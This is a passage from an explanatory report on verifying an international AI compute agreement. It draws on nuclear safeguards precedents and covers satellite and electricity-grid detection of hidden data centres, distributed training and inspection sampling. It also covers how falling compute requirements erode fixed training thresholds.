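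### What the Additional Protocol added

In May 1997, the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept in addition to its standard safeguards agreement. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities".

States that accept the protocol must declare much more, including the whole fuel cycle from uranium mines to nuclear waste, the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment, and government-controlled research that involves no nuclear material (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Under the standard agreement, a state could develop centrifuges for years before it had any material to report.

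Inspectors also gain access to more places. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that inspectors can enter every building on a nuclear site, which would have covered the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. They can ask to visit other places when they have a question or find an inconsistency. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the notice period as at least 24 hours for any location the agency specifies outside the declared sites, and two hours for certain inspections of declared facilities. The agency can give less notice in exceptional circumstances. These periods are much shorter than the three days Iraq needed to move its magnets, although a state can still refuse entry and accept the consequences.

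The protocol has gaps because states had to agree to it. Its equipment lists omit dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. States report their exports of listed equipment but not their imports, and the agency does not verify the reports systematically. The protocol also binds only the states that accept it. Rosenthal and colleagues counted six non-nuclear-weapon members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had more than one nuclear facility and had not accepted the protocol as of March 2009: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico.

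A similar protocol for compute would have a dual-use problem. Besides chips, a hidden data centre needs transformers, chillers, generators and network switches, most of which hospitals and factories also buy.

### Why a hidden nuclear plant leaves traces

The protocol also lets the agency collect environmental samples at locations other than declared facilities. Enrichment and reprocessing plants handle uranium and plutonium as gases, liquids and powders, and it is very hard to keep every particle inside. Laboratories can measure the isotopes in tiny samples. Enriched uranium does not occur in nature and plutonium hardly does, so a few particles found where they are not expected can be strong evidence of an undeclared plant.

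Inspectors can wipe surfaces inside a building or sample the land and water around it. The IAEA reported that a team in Iraq collected water, sediment and living organisms at 15 places along the Tigris and Euphrates in November 1993, as part of its continuing monitoring. Sampling works best when inspectors already know roughly where to look. A clean sample does not rule out undeclared work at a site, because a workshop that makes centrifuges but has never handled uranium would leave no uranium traces.

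Data centres have no equivalent of these particles, so inspectors have to look for the building, electricity, cooling, equipment and staff that a working data centre needs.

### What satellites can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that distinguish an AI data centre in satellite images: cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Images taken over several months also show when builders clear the land, put on the roof and finish construction. Scher and Thiergart suggest also using infrared images, because a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. They doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. They also expect some difficulty in telling data centres from other industrial buildings, though they think cooling may be the key difference.

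Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how that difference fades as a site gets smaller:

| Size of site | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Hardly unusual; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

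The largest of these sites stands out because its chips need a lot of cooling for the space they occupy. Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers next to a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore a good reason to look more closely.

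Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can mostly detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner does not try to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, and there are many more buildings to check. They cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

There is little evidence for the 10-megawatt figure, which comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be well below 10. These results also do not show how many ordinary factories the classifier would flag if inspectors searched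 a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Deliberate concealment makes the limit even less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Their only firm upper limit comes from the worldwide chip count, which includes perhaps a million chips with no traceable owner. They describe concealment as under-investigated, so the range is best read as a sign of how little is known.

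Analysts also have to know where to point the satellite. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that its searches of news and public records will miss some obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Clymer's classifier succeeded with data centres a tenth of that size, so finding a site is evidently harder than recognising it in an image.

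Suppose the state in the worked example puts the 32,500 undeclared H100s for its 90-day run in one building. They would draw more than 30 megawatts, so satellites would probably find the building unless the state took care to conceal it. If the state were willing to wait a year, it would need only about 8,000 chips, just below the limit.

### Training spread over many sites

A state could also divide the chips among several sites. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips exchange results after every step. In distributed training, each site holds its own copy of the model and trains it for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The sites exchange much less data, so they can be far apart, and each can be too small to attract attention.

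Nobody has publicly used this method at the scale of the worked example. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) reports that the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a two-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. Rahman extrapolates to larger runs and considers chip tracking, whistleblowers, intelligence work and limits on unregistered hardware the most effective countermeasures. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

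The draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) addresses the problem through its definition of a "covered chip cluster", a group of chips that may operate only at a monitored site. As Scher and colleagues now define it, a group is covered if it has either

- more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or
- more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

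Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, if their machines can exchange more than 25 gigabits of data per second, or if someone has networked them to work together. Scher and colleagues wanted limits that ordinary people would not break by accident. Very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and 25 gigabits per second is faster than internet connections outside data centres. But the bandwidth limit may not be low enough to prevent distributed training. Ansari quotes Al Ramiah and colleagues, who call the usefulness of network restrictions "increasingly questionable" because developers can now train large models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

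The original definition had no memory limit. It covered chips that work together over a network, so distributed training was already forbidden. However, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that this was hard to enforce, because the owner of a small group of chips could deny that it belonged to a larger network. Inspectors can check how much memory is in a room without proving what the chips were doing.

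Memory matters because each site has to hold a copy of the model, and a developer limited to a smaller model needs more computing to reach the same quality. The old definition let owners keep more memory outside monitored sites by choosing chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. The larger version of Nvidia's A100, for example, has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of its speed, so an owner could have kept about 50 of them outside a monitored site. The memory limit reduces that to 16. MIRI estimates that with this change, secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

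### Looking for 26 kilowatts

Satellites cannot pick out a site with 16 chips, but its electricity use is substantial. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, or about 26 with cooling. That is about as much as 20 American households use, so a private house would be an unlikely hiding place.

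A training site with its own electricity meter would stand out among businesses because it uses a lot of power and runs around the clock. Only 16 percent of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, and most of them use much more power during working hours than at night. The difference shows in a building's load factor, its average load divided by its peak, which is about 0.5 for a typical business. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. An operator who ran the chips only during the day to look normal would need about twice as many to do the same work.

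Grid companies can also compare the power going into a line with the total on the customers' meters along it. Apart from losses in the wires, the two should match. This is a material balance for electricity, and it has worked at about the scale needed to find undeclared computing sites. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 growing sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company, BC Hydro, combined readings from its lines and meters to locate the thefts and reduced them by more than 80 percent.

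The precedent's obvious weakness is that the growers were stealing power. Theft shows up as a gap between the power sent down the line and the power metered, and a data centre that pays its bills leaves no such gap. To find a paying customer, the power company has to look for suspicious patterns of use, which raises privacy questions. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and a civil-liberties group sued. Parshall notes that American law gives businesses less protection than homes against such searches.

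### 130 sites among 235,000

A more careful operator would put the chips inside a business that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall assumes the business must use at least five times as much as the hidden site, since the site's use would otherwise be noticeable. About 235,000 sites in the United States use enough to hide 16 chips. Meter data can narrow the search to these sites, but inspectors then have to visit them.

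To complete 10^26 operations within two years, an operator would need about 130 sites of 16 chips. (Parshall assumes fast 8-bit arithmetic. At the 16-bit speed in the worked example, the operator would need roughly twice as many.) Inspectors can use the same formula as for sampling chips from a register. With *N* candidate sites, *d* hidden ones and a 5 percent chance β of missing them all, the number of random visits is

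$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right) = 235{,}000 \times \left(1 - 0.05^{1/130}\right) \approx 5{,}400$$

Over two years, that is about 2,700 visits a year. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, does about 30,000 inspections a year, so the number is manageable for a large country. Inspectors would also have an even chance of finding a site within the first six months, long before the run was complete. That site would give them only 16 chips, and they would need records or witnesses to find the other 129 sites.

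Small sites are harder to notice, but the operator needs more of them, and a random search only has to find one. The search is therefore easiest for the largest runs:

| Size of run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Visits a year for a 95% chance of finding one | Visits a year in Parshall's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

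The worst case allows for small sites hidden within much larger businesses. These figures also assume that the operator can get around the memory limit. If every site obeys the limit, a run of 10^26 operations needs 298 sites and the number of visits falls to 1,172 a year, so the limit helps inspectors even when the operator complies.

Electricity records are also useful for finding the large hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out. A run of 10^27 operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s in one place, drawing some 32 megawatts. Only about fifty American industrial sites use five times that much, so inspectors could visit them all. Most are refineries, steel mills, chemical plants or similar facilities.

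All these results depend on assumptions that favour the inspectors. The number of sites comes from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller training runs. Parshall also assumes that every visit to a hidden site reveals it. If inspectors overlooked the chips half the time, they would need about 10,700 visits instead of 5,400.

Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own electricity, which would not appear in a utility's customer records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a fairly straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. An off-grid site would still need generating equipment and usually fuel, which inspectors could look for, but nobody has worked out how many visits that would take.

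A bigger difficulty for an international agreement is that the calculation relies on honest meter readings. A government looking for a private company that has broken the law can reasonably rely on them, but in the worked example the government is the suspect. It could alter the records of a utility it controls, or put the chips on a military base. Foreign inspectors would need their own meters on the grid. Parshall would measure on local lines, and the United States alone has about 200,000 of them. A state might also reasonably object to letting a rival map its electricity use in such detail. Parshall's method suits a government policing its own territory much better than one government checking another.

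### Public records, insiders and intelligence

The IAEA compares a state's declarations with inspectors' measurements and with information from other sources. Krawec writes that much of this outside information comes through the Open Source Information System, a database that collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts check the tags and use the material in the yearly review of each state. A similar database for AI could include patents and shipping records for computing hardware. It would be incomplete, but it could give inspectors a reason to ask about a particular building.

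Baker and colleagues suggest asking the suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment for their records, which could reveal a building that has no declared owner. They would also adapt the IAEA's design information verification, in which inspectors check that a facility matches its plans. For a data centre, this would include looking for hidden rooms. A secret cluster inside a declared site, much like the secret work at Tuwaitha, would be hard to find in any other way, because satellites and electricity records would show a data centre where inspectors expected one.

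People who know about a hidden site may also report it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering by member states, and challenge inspections, which are visits to a place that another party finds suspicious. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a distributed run secret, partly because the operator would need technicians at tens of thousands of sites.

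That argument is convincing only for very large runs. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^27 operations would need almost 34,000 sites under the memory limit, but a run of 10^26 would need only 298. A 16-chip site needs a technician about once a year, so one or two people could maintain 130 of them. Electricians, internet providers and building owners might also notice something. A company would struggle to keep them all quiet, but a government could choose people it trusted and threaten anyone who talked.

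Iraq was such a government, yet its secrets slowly came out. In September 1991, a tip from intelligence sources led inspectors to two buildings in central Baghdad, where they seized documents on the design of a bomb. Iraqi officials held the team in a car park for three days to get the papers back. After four more years of inspections, Iraq was still hiding important parts of the programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq released considerable new information about its centrifuges and the explosive part of the bomb only after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left the country in August 1995.

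Tips can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that it no longer had. An inspectorate for compute would need intelligence to find small hidden sites, but it would also need the right to visit them and check what is there.

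## Lowering the threshold as less compute does more

The search for hidden chips rested on the assumption that a forbidden model takes 10^26 operations to train. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, so a site that is too small to train such a model this year may be large enough in three years. Skilled designers can also make a bomb with less plutonium than the official figure, but they still need some minimum amount.

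### How little plutonium is enough

In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) argued that the IAEA's significant quantities, including 8 kilograms for plutonium, were about eight times too high. They estimated that a team with little technical skill would need 3 kilograms of plutonium for a one-kiloton explosion, and a highly skilled team about 1 kilogram. For 20 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, they estimated 6 and 3 kilograms respectively.

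Skill matters because the critical mass depends on density. For a sphere of metal, it falls with the square of the density:

$$m_c \propto \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

At twice the normal density, a quarter of the metal is enough for a critical mass. But explosives can compress metal only so far, and a design with less than the critical mass at the highest density they can reach will not work.

The IAEA has kept its figures. The argument for them is that they describe a first bomb made by an inexperienced state and allow for metal lost in conversion and machining. Lower figures would also be harder to meet. A yearly balance at Rokkasho could reliably detect a loss only if it was at least 263 kilograms, which is 33 significant quantities at 8 kilograms each but would be 263 at one kilogram each.

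Nobody knows of a similar minimum for compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls in less than two years by a factor of eight, which is the full range of the dispute over the nuclear threshold.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers express progress in algorithmic efficiency as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs *C* operations to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only *C_new*, the gain is

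$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C_{new}}$$

One way to estimate the yearly gain is to pick a level of performance and track how quickly the least compute used to reach it falls. Another is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, treating compute and release date as separate causes of performance. Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

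*The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026, describes the weaknesses of such estimates, including his own. Developers often don't disclose training compute, and each benchmark is useful for only a few years, so there are few data points. The results can also be noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which implies an absurd yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times. The 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories were equally efficient at any given time, which Parker Whitfill has argued could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

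Even so, most estimates suggest that the compute needed falls several-fold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on a general capability index.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
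|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models | 2.7-fold (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Algorithmic efficiency in general | 2- to 6-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, including later stages | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level that others have reached | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted mean) |

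The higher figures cover more of what developers do, such as training a finished model to reason at length. The weights in MIRI's 60-fold figure are subjective, so the median is probably safer to use. But an inspectorate should worry about catching up, since a secret run can be dangerous without producing anything new.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because one is for training, another is Amodei's guess, and the third comes from the falling price of running open models.

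### Gains that depend on scale

The 2024 study implied that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient in 11 years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured the compute needed to reach the same error. All the changes they tested came to less than a factor of 10. According to published estimates, inventions they did not test added less than another factor of 10, so the two groups together explain a gain of less than 100 times, far short of 22,000.

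They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target but 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated total progress at a factor of about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88 percent of that progress on a logarithmic scale.

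The extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. The experiments also did not test better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress.

If the result holds, it is mildly good news for inspectors. A state that keeps shrinking its secret run would apply each new method at a smaller scale, where the method helps less, so the compute it needs would fall more slowly.

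But small models have improved very quickly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute needed for a modest score on a broad test of knowledge fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by nearly 8,000 when small developers were included. Some of that fall probably reflects distillation, since the count leaves out the compute that went into a teacher model. But a state can use distillation too, so an inspectorate should not assume that small training runs will keep producing weak models. A factor of three a year is a reasonable working figure for the fall in required compute, but a cautious estimate would assume a faster one.

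### Better chips are a separate trend

Training also gets cheaper because chips improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, keep the two trends apart:

$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b)$$

Here *i* dollars buy *b* operations, which produce a model with performance *p*. Better hardware improves *f_h*, and better algorithms and data improve *f_a*. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing speed a dollar bought doubled about every two years. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

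A compute account already adjusts for much of the improvement in hardware because it counts H100-equivalents and operations rather than chips or dollars. Only better algorithms and data make a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations out of date.

Better chips make the same operations easier to hide. Parshall estimates that one air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has slightly more computing power than 16 H100s but draws about 18 kilowatts, including cooling, instead of 26. Liquid cooling could reduce that to about 15 kilowatts, but it needs specialised plumbing that might attract attention.

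### How quickly the hidden run shrinks

Ten thousand H100s working at 40 percent of their peak speed take 293 days to complete 10^26 operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model in the same 293 days after *t* years is

$$N(t) = \frac{10{,}000}{g^t}$$

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
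|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6,700 | 4,400 | 3,000 | 16 years |
| 3-fold | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 | 6 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 3 years |

The starting site, with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, is already at the limit of what satellites can be expected to find if the owner makes no effort to hide it. At a threefold gain a year, the site needs about a tenth of its original power after two years, and its cooling equipment looks much like a supermarket's from above. At a 1.5-fold gain, it still draws over 4 megawatts after two years, so satellites might still detect it, and it would be a large customer for any power company.

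The last column shows when the run would fit within the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep without monitoring. From then on, someone could carry out the run in secret without needing a secret site.

The 1.5-fold rate is an assumption about a world with a treaty. Rahman used it to model an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would restrict research as well as training. Parshall uses the same rate to work out the longest training run worth starting:

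$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. If a run would take longer than *T*, the developer does better to start later with better chips and methods. At today's rates, *T* is about four and a half months. With progress as slow as Rahman assumes under a treaty, it is about two years.

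Slower progress therefore keeps the threshold useful for longer, but it also makes a slow run worthwhile. A state that has to finish 10^26 operations in four and a half months needs about 21,000 H100s, while one that can take two years needs about 4,000. Inspectors would have more time to find the smaller site, but it would be harder to detect.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model each year, which benefits the largest developers too. If everyone has the same methods, the developer with the most compute keeps its lead and usually discovers new capabilities first, and smaller developers reach them later.

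An agreement can therefore last much longer if it aims to oversee whichever models are the most capable, because the number of developers at the frontier stays small and their runs stay large. An agreement that aims to keep a specific capability out of reach, such as expert help with a biological weapon, has to deal with more potential violators every year.

Mertens and colleagues found evidence for the leaders' advantage. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models in their data, and the compute used for the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the period they studied. For a model that scored 50 percent on the test, ten times more compute would have raised the score to about 69 percent. But their data end in March 2025, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the following year without much growth in training compute.

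Even if compute stays this important, a leader can lose its advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a performance ceiling. Once a model recognises handwritten digits almost perfectly, the leader gains little from more compute and everyone else catches up. Some dangerous capabilities may work the same way, since a model that can design a working weapon is dangerous even if other models are better. A leader can also give its advantage away by publishing its model's weights.

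Declared developers' lead over anyone training in secret also depends on their being allowed to keep training larger models. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates for recent years, then in three years a secret run of 10^26 operations will be 125 times smaller relative to the largest runs than it is today. A treaty that bans larger runs would hold declared developers at the limit, while someone training in secret would need less and less compute to match them. Such a treaty therefore has to deal with falling compute requirements much sooner than an agreement that only requires developers to declare and test their largest models.

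### Keeping the threshold up to date

Legislators have mostly relied on reviews to adjust thresholds. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so. Some of the Commission's advisers want to raise the threshold to 10^26 because so many models now exceed 10^25. Raising it makes sense for a law about the frontier, but a treaty meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach would need to lower it. Scher and colleagues would also allow changes after their agreement takes effect. Only a few governments, starting with the United States and China, would have to approve a change, so that changes can be made quickly.

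Reviews would be difficult because governments would have to agree on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers cannot agree on. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After two years, the low estimate would justify lowering a 10^26 threshold to about 10^25, and the high estimate to about 3 × 10^22. Each government could pick the estimate that suited its own industry.

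A threshold that fell automatically would avoid the repeated negotiation and let developers know years ahead what they had to declare. If it fell threefold each year, a threshold of 10^26 would be 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, slightly less than DeepSeek-R1 took to train. Many more companies and perhaps some universities would have to report their work. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, and at the same rate a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would drop below a single chip in two and a half years. If the negotiators chose the wrong rate, it would stay in force until they could agree on another.

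Capability tests deal with the problem more directly, because the compute threshold only approximates capability. But Barnett argues that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, and that researchers cannot yet translate scores into levels of risk. Tests also require inspectors to know that the model exists, and they come after training, by which time the chips already hold many copies of it and inspectors can't rule out hidden ones.

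Tests would be more useful for deciding where to set the threshold. Large developers usually reach a capability first, so their test results give some warning of what smaller developers will be able to do later. Pilz and colleagues want large developers to share these results with governments, which could use the time to prepare defences. A treaty body could use them to lower the threshold before smaller developers could reach a dangerous capability, though it would still have to guess how long that would take.

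Of these remedies, only limits on research would slow the fall in compute requirements. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. He sees an advantage in how few people can advance the frontier, since a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

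These limits would also be the hardest to verify. Researchers could move to countries that do not cooperate, and states might refuse to open classified programmes even if they contained nothing forbidden. Tracking researchers would become much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves, which AI companies are trying to achieve. The restrictions would also prohibit some legitimate science, including work that makes harmless models cheaper.

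Limits on training might slow research on their own. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress because some inventions look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them, so capabilities eventually stop improving if compute stops growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a less extreme model, in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

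This makes the 1.5-fold rate plausible, but nobody has observed AI research under such limits. Improvements in data may depend less on scale, and laboratories that could no longer train larger models would have a strong reason to assign their best people to small ones. A treaty should therefore not rely on a 1.5-fold rate until its members have measured it.

### Hidden sites become undetectable first

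Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that, as the threshold fell, the search for hidden sites would be the first part of an inspection system to stop working, while chip tracking and the monitoring of known sites would mostly become more expensive.

Chip tracking remains effective for longer because the register lists every chip individually. A secret chip factory might eventually become feasible if much simpler chips were good enough, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

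Inspectors would have to check more chips as the threshold falls. In the state with a million declared chips, inspectors who check yearly have to notice about 8,000 missing chips, which takes 375 random checks. If the compute needed for a run falls threefold each year, about 300 chips could do the equivalent run after three years, and inspectors would need about 10,000 checks. That is a lot of work, but it covers only one percent of the declared chips, and software can check them all if the chips can prove their identity over a network.

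Searching becomes harder as the threshold falls, because smaller sites give off weaker signals and resemble more ordinary buildings. By Parshall's method, finding a distributed run of 10^26 operations among American businesses takes about 2,650 random visits a year. A run of 10^24 operations would need only two 16-chip sites, and finding it would take about 91,000 visits a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it drops from 10^26 to 10^24 operations in just over four years.

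Monitoring known sites depends less on the threshold because inspectors already know where the chips are. If they can't tell what the chips are doing, they can insist that the operator switch them off. This works best for recent AI chips, because older and general-purpose chips often lack built-in security features. A low enough threshold would make those chips matter too. Barnett expects compute-based controls to become infeasible eventually if efficiency keeps improving, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model.

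Chips left off a state's first declaration become a bigger problem over time, even if the state never adds to them. Suppose a state leaves out 1,100 H100s, which would initially need more than seven years to complete 10^26 operations. After two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, they could train an equally capable model in about 293 days. Some of the chips would have failed by then, but probably not most. Inspectors therefore have the best chance of finding a hidden stock in the first year or two, while the state still needs thousands of chips in one place to make good use of it.
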